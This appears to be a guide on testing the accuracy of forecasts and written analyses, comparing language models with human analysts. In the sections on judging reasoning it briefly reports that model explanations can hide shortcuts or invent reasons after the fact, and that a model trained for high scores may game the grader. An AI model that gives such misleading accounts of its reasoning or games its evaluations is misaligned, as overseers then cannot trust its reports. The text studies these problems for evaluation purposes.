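For 11 of the 14 documents, the readers inferred the probabilities years after publication. They may have known how events turned out, and read "fair chance" as a higher probability if the event had happened. For the other three, the Stratfor forecasts for 2011, they inferred the probabilities before most of the events were due.

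Testers can skip this step if the analysts recorded numerical probabilities. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published a study of Canadian strategic intelligence forecasts that had such probabilities. They found good calibration and discrimination, and where the forecasts were off, the analysts had mostly been too cautious.

Stastny and Lehner compared the reports with a prediction market open to staff across several intelligence agencies. For each question, up to four experienced analysts inferred a probability from the reports, and the researchers used the market price from the day each analyst answered. Across the 99 questions, the market was closer to the truth by an average of 11.4 percentage points. This may be partly because analysts sometimes read a report months after publication, while the market price reflected the latest news. Reading the reports also didn't make the analysts'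 own forecasts more accurate on average. When analysts moved their forecasts away from a report's, their forecasts tended to become more accurate.

### What "likely" means to a language model

When a language model writes "unlikely", the reader may assume a different probability from the one the model would give as a number. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. They repeated each request ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

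The models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most other expressions, the models gave higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people put at about 37.

Petridis and colleagues also added up the numbers for pairs of opposites. "Likely" and "unlikely" together came to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, while "probable" and "improbable" came to 84 and about 91. The models' numbers for these four words were therefore about 4.5 points higher on average than people's. There was only weak evidence that the difference was larger for negative words such as "unlikely".

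If a model uses words the way it reads them, people will slightly underestimate the probabilities behind its text. This has little effect on a score, since misreading a probability by 5 points worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Disagreement between individual readers matters far more. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 30% to 80%. If a writer uses "likely" to mean 70% and a reader takes it to mean 40%, the expected score worsens by 0.3² = 0.09. Relying on a single reader is therefore a bigger concern for a tester than the average gap between models and people.

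To test whether models use and read words consistently, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a word that describes it, and later asked what number the word represents. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
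| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The larger models were fairly consistent, but even the best were off by 4 or 5 points after converting a number to a word and back. Asking models to explain their numbers sometimes caused stranger errors. In one run, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rated "almost certain" at 1% because it had estimated how often the wording of the request would occur in ordinary text. The study used one wording for each request and gave the expressions without context, so it can't show how models read "likely" in a report about heat pumps.

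Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, instead looked at how often models are right when they use each expression. They had models answer quiz questions and express their confidence in words. They then fitted a number to each expression so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. For answers containing a single expression, the fitted number should be close to the share that were right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on science questions.

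| Expression | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 68% | 92% |
| I think | 71% | 63% |
| Very likely | 36% | 85% |
| Likely | 0% | 66% |

Taken at face value, the 0% would mean GPT-4o was almost always wrong when "likely" was its only expression of confidence. Duan and colleagues warn that fitted numbers can be unstable for rare expressions such as "faint chance", but they count "likely" among the common ones.

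The table doesn't prove their conclusion that the model and people use these words to mean different things. GPT-4o may well use "very likely" to mean 85% and simply be overconfident. A tester who replaced 85% with the fitted 36% before scoring would be correcting the model's mistakes and then crediting the model with the correction. The tester should score a text using the probabilities that readers would take its words to mean. The fitted numbers, like recalibrated probabilities, are more useful for deciding how far to trust the model's next text.

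A table fitted on one model or subject may not suit another. With the human readings, GPT-4o's words separated its right and wrong answers on a set of school maths problems less well than guessing would (an AUC of 0.41, where guessing gives 0.5). Fitted numbers raised the AUC to about 0.6. Numbers fitted on one model's answers to the science questions also worked on other models, with AUCs from 0.60 to 0.72. All these tests used questions with known answers, so the numbers may not hold for forecasts.

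Ulmer and colleagues found similar inconsistency in five commercial models, whose use of such expressions depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. Confident wording matched correct answers almost perfectly in some cases but accompanied wrong answers in others.

A tester who can still reach the model can more simply ask it for a probability for each claim as it writes the analysis. Readers who see only the text can then estimate the probability it implies. If the model gives 55% to a claim that readers take to be 80% likely, the forecast may be sound, but the writing misleads people. Scoring the two numbers separately shows whether the problem is in the forecast or the wording.

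### How reliably models extract claims

Splitting hundreds of reports into claims by hand is slow, so testers will want to use a language model. The best available evidence comes from finance. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, had GPT-4o mini read tens of thousands of stock analysts' reports in segments of up to 2,000 characters. The model listed the information sources, topics and methods of analysis in each segment, and judged whether each item implied that the company's earnings would rise or fall.

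Two students checked the model's output for 198 segments. One judged it fully correct for 79% of them and the other for 92%, but they agreed that it was fully correct for only 73%. At that 73% rate, if errors were independent, a report of ten segments would be fully correct about 4% of the time (0.73¹⁰).

That figure is a strict measure, because one mistake makes a whole segment count as wrong. When items are counted individually, using the stricter student's judgment each time, 3% of sources, 9% of methods and 11% of topics were wrong or missing. The students also disagreed about what counts as a mistake, with one finding 45 wrong topics among 670 and the other only 3. In one dispute, the model had filed the effect of COVID on a company under the company rather than the wider economy, and either choice is reasonable.

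The number of items also depended on the length of the segments the researchers divided the text into. In a sample of 200 reports, the model found an average of 14.7 topics about the company with segments of 1,500 characters and 10.7 with segments of 2,500. A tester who averages scores over all the claims in a text would get a different result for each segment length, because minor claims appear or disappear. Fixing the length in advance stops anyone from choosing the one that gives the best score. The tester can also agree on a few central claims and score those separately.

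Extracting forecasts is probably harder than extracting topics. The model has to distinguish forecasts from descriptions, keep any conditions attached to a forecast, and detect when two sentences make the same claim. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and current models should do better, but the study gives no error rate for extracting dated forecasts with any model.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, asked the same ten questions about every report instead of using open-ended extraction. They used 41,640 reports on American shares that one brokerage published between 2017 and 2026. One question is whether the analyst expects revenue to grow from the year before. A Qwen model answered each question with a score from −3 (strongly unfavourable) to +3 (strongly favourable) and quoted a sentence from the report as evidence. The model had to leave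 the score empty if the report didn't discuss the subject, and could use 0 only for a neutral view.

Kim and Lim then tested whether the scores could predict the next change to an analyst's target price, the price the analyst expects the share to reach. This test compares a text with a simple trend. Analysts raised their target in 37% of cases when they had raised it the time before, and in 23% when they had left it unchanged. The table shows how well different information predicted the next change, measured by AUC.

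| Information used | Raise or no change | Cut or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Latest change in target price | 0.557 | 0.551 |
| Latest change and industry | 0.621 | 0.579 |
| Latest change, industry and the ten scores | 0.640 | 0.612 |

The improvement between the top and bottom rows came largely from knowing the industry, so comparing only those two rows would overstate what the reports' text contributed. The scores added just 0.019 and 0.033. They also predict what analysts will do next, not whether the analysts are right about the company. A score of +2 for revenue growth has no threshold, date or probability, so someone would need to add these before testing it against actual revenue.

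### Asking for a story instead of a forecast

A model may forecast worse when it writes a narrative than when it answers a question directly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from Metaculus. Lu asked for a probability in the direct version and, in the narrative version, for a script set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. The models got the same news articles in both versions and answered each question five times. The table gives Brier scores for the median answer.

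| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Script, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Script, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script on the larger set, and ten did worse on the smaller one. Lu saved the articles for the smaller set on the day each question opened, so later edits to them can't explain the result there. The two Claude models were far too cautious in their scripts, giving about a 50% chance to events that happened about 80% of the time.

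These results apply to models of that time, and current ones may behave differently. A fictional script also differs from a trend report. Lu had to insist in the prompt that the two forecasters never get anything wrong, because otherwise some models wrote scenes in which the forecasters regretted a mistake. Still, a tester shouldn't assume that a written analysis contains the model's best forecasts. The tester can easily check by turning the analysis into questions, asking the same model those questions directly in a new conversation, and scoring both sets of probabilities when the questions resolve.

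### What the text left out

A model could describe heat pump sales accurately but never mention that the government was about to end its subsidy for them. Every claim in the text might score well even though it left out the most important event of the year.

A fixed questionnaire like Kim and Lim's can reveal such gaps before the outcomes are known. In their data, about 65% of reports had nothing on dividends or share buybacks, while only 3% had nothing on upcoming events that might move the share price. But a questionnaire can't reveal that a report left out a topic if the questionnaire's designers overlooked it too.

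To find those, the tester has to wait until the period is over. Someone who hasn't read the text then lists the main developments, for example from year-end reviews in the trade press, and the tester checks which of them the text had raised as possibilities. If the text raised 7 of 12 developments, its coverage is 58%. Nobody could have foreseen some of the 12, so this percentage means little until the tester compares it with the coverage of other texts written on the same date and checked against the same list.

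A model could raise its coverage by mentioning everything, so the tester should look at coverage and accuracy together. Research by Xue and colleagues suggests that coverage can rise while accuracy falls. After the data company FactSet added an AI assistant to its platform, analysts' reports that cited FactSet covered 24% more topics than before, relative to other reports, but the accompanying earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. The decline was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, who may have had too little time to digest the extra material. The researchers could tell whether a report cited FactSet, but not whether its author had used the assistant.

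### Right direction, wrong pace

Trend reports often look ten years ahead, and their authors rarely go back to check them. But Firetail's *Looking back from the horizon* reviews two of the consultancy's own reports, one from 2015 on the chemical sciences up to 2030 and one from 2014 on British international development up to 2024. A few of the developments Firetail had flagged became defining trends, it had underestimated several, and one or two faded or reversed.

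Firetail points out that a forecast can get the direction of a trend right but its pace or scale wrong, or correctly predict a change but be wrong about how it happens or whom it affects. Firetail reports that it underestimated more trends than it got backwards, which suggests that direction was easier to predict than pace or scale.

The evidence is weak, though. Firetail judged its own work by impression, not measurement. Because the original reports contained no actual forecasts, it had to reconstruct what they had implied. It also looked only at developments it had flagged, so the review can't show what the reports missed. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, warn that experts who review their own work without measuring accuracy often draw the wrong lessons. They found that many people in intelligence nevertheless prefer such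 reviews. According to Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, much of what intelligence analysts regard as good practice comes from respected insiders, and few people have tested it.

A tester can measure how wrong a forecast was about the pace of change by giving the same forecast several deadlines. Suppose the heat pump text also implied that the share of homes would probably pass 25% by the end of 2028, but the share didn't pass 25% until 2030.

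| Deadline | Implied probability | Over 25% by then? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| End of 2028 | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| End of 2029 | 85% | No | 0.72 |
| End of 2030 | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Adding 3 percentage points a year to the 2025 share of 15% would have put the date in 2029, a year closer to the truth than the text's date. All four questions depend on one event, so a tester would need many such forecasts to show that a model usually predicts dates that are too early. The text would have scored almost perfectly if the only question had been whether the share would be higher in 2030 than in 2025.

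## Judging the written reasoning behind a forecast

Most forecasts about 2035 come with an explanation, which a tester can read today. If good explanations reliably accompanied accurate forecasts, the tester could grade the reasoning instead of waiting for the outcome. Researchers can test this with old forecasting tournaments, because many participants explained their forecasts and the outcomes are now known.

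### Sixty signs of good and bad reasoning

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 55,463 explanations that Good Judgment Project forecasters wrote during a geopolitical tournament between 2011 and 2015. Half of the explanations had 35 words or fewer.

The researchers defined 60 reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and wrote down in advance how they expected each to relate to accuracy. They expected better forecasts to accompany "statistical reasoning", such as using past cases to work out a base rate, and worse forecasts to accompany "simplification bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simple one. GPT-4o read each question, forecast and explanation, and rated every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). A statistical model combined these ratings into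 a single score, using weights fitted to other explanations. The scoring cost about $400.

The researchers measured the accuracy of a single forecast by how much its Brier score improved on that of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts on the same question. They also measured each forecaster's accuracy over a season. The table gives correlations with accuracy from their four studies. Each row has its own sample, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

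| Markers compared with | Single forecasts: markers | Single forecasts: alternative | Forecasters: markers | Forecasters: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older text measures | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Human ratings | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Human ratings, separate study | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The older measures of text mostly count types of words or estimate how complex an argument is. The markers clearly outperform them, but a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy is still weak. If scores and accuracy followed a normal distribution, the better-scoring of two random explanations would accompany the more accurate forecast about 56% of the time. When whole forecasters are compared, much of the luck averages out, and the correlation of 0.51 corresponds to about 67%.

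The markers are more useful for identifying poor forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. The lowest group's Brier scores were 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's were 0.04 worse. Accuracy rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three.

### What readers like

In the third study, experienced forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 explanations. They generally preferred features of good forecasts, such as facts and concrete details, but they also favoured length. The square root of the word count had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings and −0.03 with accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the researchers controlled for the other patterns, but it barely affected the ratings. Raters disagreed a lot, with an average correlation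 of 0.33 between two people who had rated the same explanations.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human raters, because only GPT-4o saw the probability that went with each explanation. The marker with the largest positive weight was whether the forecast and the explanation agreed, which nobody can judge without seeing the forecast.

The fourth study used 42,809 explanations from a different experiment. This time, human ratings of helpfulness predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did. Longer explanations again got higher ratings.

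This last study also addressed a possible leak. GPT-4o's training data covers the events of 2011 to 2015, so the outcomes may have influenced how it scored the reasoning behind the older forecasts. The markers worked almost as well on the new questions, which resolved in summer 2025, long after GPT-4o's training data ended. But there were only 24 new questions, so this evidence is weaker than the number of explanations suggests.

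### Explanations written by models

People wrote all these explanations, so the results may not apply to language models. The markers mainly identify the worst explanations, such as those that rely on gut feeling, and models seldom write that way. Models can also easily produce a base rate, a counterargument and a list of uncertainties for almost any forecast, so these features may be poor indicators of its accuracy.

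In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) checked 150 research logs by hand for errors such as overstated evidence, faulty logic and unsupported changes in probability. The logs came from AI agents forecasting 30 live Polymarket questions. Forecasts with such errors fell on the right side of 50% about as often as forecasts without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't be used to detect faulty reasoning, but the result also means that finding these errors didn't help identify wrong forecasts. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a link, and checking only which side of 50% a forecast falls on doesn't measure overconfidence.

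Their training experiment offers some evidence that grading the reasoning is useful. Another model, GLM-5.2, graded a forecaster's searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes without knowing the outcomes. Each stage of research earned a reward between 0 and 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as an invented fact. On 229 ForecastBench questions, this training improved a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151 with one algorithm and to 0.176 with another. In a simpler setup, where the model didn't periodically summarize its research, the gains were 0.001 and 0.019. The grading must have rewarded some useful habits, at least in the better setup, but that doesn't mean a tester could use the grades to pick out the accurate forecasts.

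In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues also had a model grade forecasters' reasoning. GPT-5 scored 0.95 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash for combining evidence, but no higher for extracting it from the sources. Such comparisons are fairer when all the forecasters have the same sources, as they do in Prophet Arena and in Bench to the Future 2, which uses a frozen corpus.

### Checking research judgments against later papers

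Some judgments never resolve as Yes or No, such as which research problem a team should tackle next. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 500 such judgments in four areas of AI research. Each task was to predict which direction would gain momentum, identify a bottleneck, rank possible projects, or choose a suitable conference for a paper.

The systems could use only papers published before a cutoff date, usually September 30, 2025, from a collection of 6,580. The researchers used later papers, up to March 2026, only to check the answers. A language model drafted the reference answers and human experts revised and approved them. Each answer received up to four scores, all between 0 and 1:

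| Score | What it measures | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Whether the answer's claims match later developments | A model compares the claims with a hidden list, checking both how many are right and how much of the list they cover |
| Future alignment | Whether the decision matches the hidden reference | Text similarity for directions and bottlenecks, agreement in order for rankings, and a weighted mix for conferences |
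| Traceability | Whether the earlier papers support the decision | A model compares three main parts of the decision with passages the system had retrieved |
| Persuasiveness | Whether a reviewer would want to act on the answer | A statistical model predicts human ratings after training on 1,200 rated answers |

Research agents, which search and reason in several steps, scored an average of 0.050 higher on persuasiveness than the same models without any papers, but only 0.022 higher on future alignment. Across 10,000 answers, the rank correlation between persuasiveness and future alignment was just 0.089, and it was slightly negative within each of the four underlying models.

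This link may look weak partly because of how it was measured. On directions and bottlenecks, average alignment was between 0.57 and 0.64 for every model and method, so text similarity hardly distinguished them. Using predicted ratings instead of real ones also adds noise.

An answer can cite its evidence well and still reach the opposite conclusion from the reference. In one example, an agent had to rank five research directions for visual world models, which are AI systems that simulate how a scene changes. It ranked "embodied evaluation", which tests whether such models help with physical tasks, last because the tests were still immature. The reference ranked it first because immature tests meant the field needed better ones. The answer scored 0.892 for traceability and 0.200 for future alignment.

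When Tian and colleagues added a check between gathering the evidence and making the decision, average alignment rose by 0.028 and factuality by 0.051. Before choosing a bottleneck, for example, the agent had to separate causes from symptoms.

Later papers can show that researchers took up a direction, but not that it was the best choice, because funding and fashion also affect what gets studied. Many papers published within six months of a cutoff were probably already under way at the cutoff, so the test partly measures how well a system recognizes current research. The reference rankings also involve judgment, because no later event establishes which project should have ranked first.

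Jiang (2026) found similar limits in *HindSight*, which tested 200 research ideas written by a Llama model. Half came from a system that drew on earlier papers and half from the model alone. A model judge rated the two groups almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. Jiang then matched the ideas with papers from the next 30 months and scored the matches by citations and place of publication. The ideas that drew on earlier papers scored 0.297, and the model's own ideas scored 0.119. Among the ideas that drew on earlier papers, those the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower on this second measure.

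Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but this method gives a score of zero to any idea unlike anything published later, so it also penalizes truly original ideas. The Llama model's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cutoff for the ideas, so the data may include some of the papers the model seemed to predict.

### When a model grades the prose

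A model that grades explanations can overrate polished writing, as people can. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased? (2026)* reviews studies in which model judges favoured longer answers and overlooked broken logic when the final answer was right. Fake references and rich formatting swayed both models and people. Studies cited in *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that models also tend to prefer their own writing, so the grader should come from a different model family than the forecaster.

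Other people's opinions can also influence the grade. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge had to decide whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but still failed the agent after reading a false warning attributed to an expert. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how an earlier score can influence a new one. In the one case where the researchers tried remedies, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. Hiding earlier grades and the author's identity from the judge is safer.

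Reasoning before grading does seem to reduce some other biases. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), judges that reasoned first were less affected by the length and order of answers.

Small changes in procedure can also change the scores. When Karvetski and colleagues asked GPT-4o about one marker at a time instead of all 60 together, only 59.6% of its scores stayed the same. A tester should therefore choose one grading prompt in advance and keep to it. A second model can reveal unstable scores, but the two models may share biases.

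### Reasons that didn't produce the forecast

A sensible explanation may have nothing to do with how the model reached its forecast. A model might copy a market price and then write a paragraph about base rates, or remember an outcome and cite only older facts that point to it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes research showing that models' step-by-step explanations can hide shortcuts or contain reasons invented after the decision. People's explanations can mislead in the same way, which Karvetski and colleagues list as a limitation of their study.

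A researcher can test whether a stated reason affected a forecast by changing the reason and seeing whether the forecast changes. This is better than checking that the reason supports the forecast, because an invented reason can support it perfectly. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) presents a system that combines a language model with a model for forecasting numerical series. The researchers replaced a written statement about how high the values would be with five versions, from lowest to highest. The forecasts moved in the matching direction 97.0% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. This shows that the statement affected the forecasts, but not whether the rest of the written reasoning did.

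A tester can run a similar check on ordinary forecasts by changing the evidence for the stated reason. Suppose a model gives heat pump sales an 80% chance of rising and cites the continuation of a subsidy as the main reason. The tester changes the source documents to say that the subsidy ends in March, then asks for a new forecast. If the forecast stays at 80%, the subsidy probably wasn't the main reason. Hiding the market price, as ForecastBench does in some of its runs, can show whether the model relied on it.

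### Graders who know the outcome

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Suppose two analysts give equally careful reasons for putting a merger at 80%. If one merger goes through and the other fails, a grader who knows the outcomes may praise the first analyst and accuse the second of underestimating the regulators, even though one in five forecasts made at 80% should miss.

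Hindsight bias makes this worse. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reviews research in which people who knew an outcome overstated how likely it had seemed beforehand. Language models can have the same problem. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study of legal judgments in which hindsight affected models much more than it affected people.

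Nakayashiki also tested whether models learn false lessons from bad luck. In 256 invented tasks, an agent had used the more reliable of two tools and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this failure. A new session of the same model then read the lesson, with both tools' full records available, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect. Telling the model to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5%. Using the same neutral instruction after both successes and failures, with the option of recommending no change, reduced it to 3.1%.

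Outcome bias can also make reasoning scores seem more useful than they are. If graders give higher marks to forecasts they know were right, the marks will correlate with accuracy even if the graders learned nothing from the reasoning. The simplest protection is to grade each explanation before its question resolves. For past questions, the grader should be a model whose training data ended before the outcome, or a person who doesn't know what happened.

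### What reasoning scores are good for

The evidence best supports using these scores to find weak human analyses and send them back for more work. In the main tournament data, removing the lowest-scoring ninth of forecasts would have improved the average Brier score by only about 0.01, but the removed forecasts were much worse than average. The scores can also help in choosing between forecasters who have no track record, though past accuracy is a better guide once a record exists.

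A high score doesn't guarantee that a forecast is accurate or that its probability is right. It is also a poor basis for choosing between two well-argued forecasts, because the markers barely distinguish between high-scoring explanations. When Karvetski and colleagues kept only the best-explained forecasts on each question, the median forecast hardly improved.

Grading a model's written explanations is most useful for finding faults that someone can verify, such as an invented source, a misread resolution rule or a probability that contradicts the text. These faults need correcting whatever the outcome. An operator who wants to use the scores to predict accuracy should first test them on the model's own forecasts, storing each score before the question resolves. If the true correlation between score and accuracy is 0.19, the test needs about 215 unrelated forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting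 it. A model trained to earn high scores needs a new test, since it may have learned to write explanations that score well without forecasting any better.
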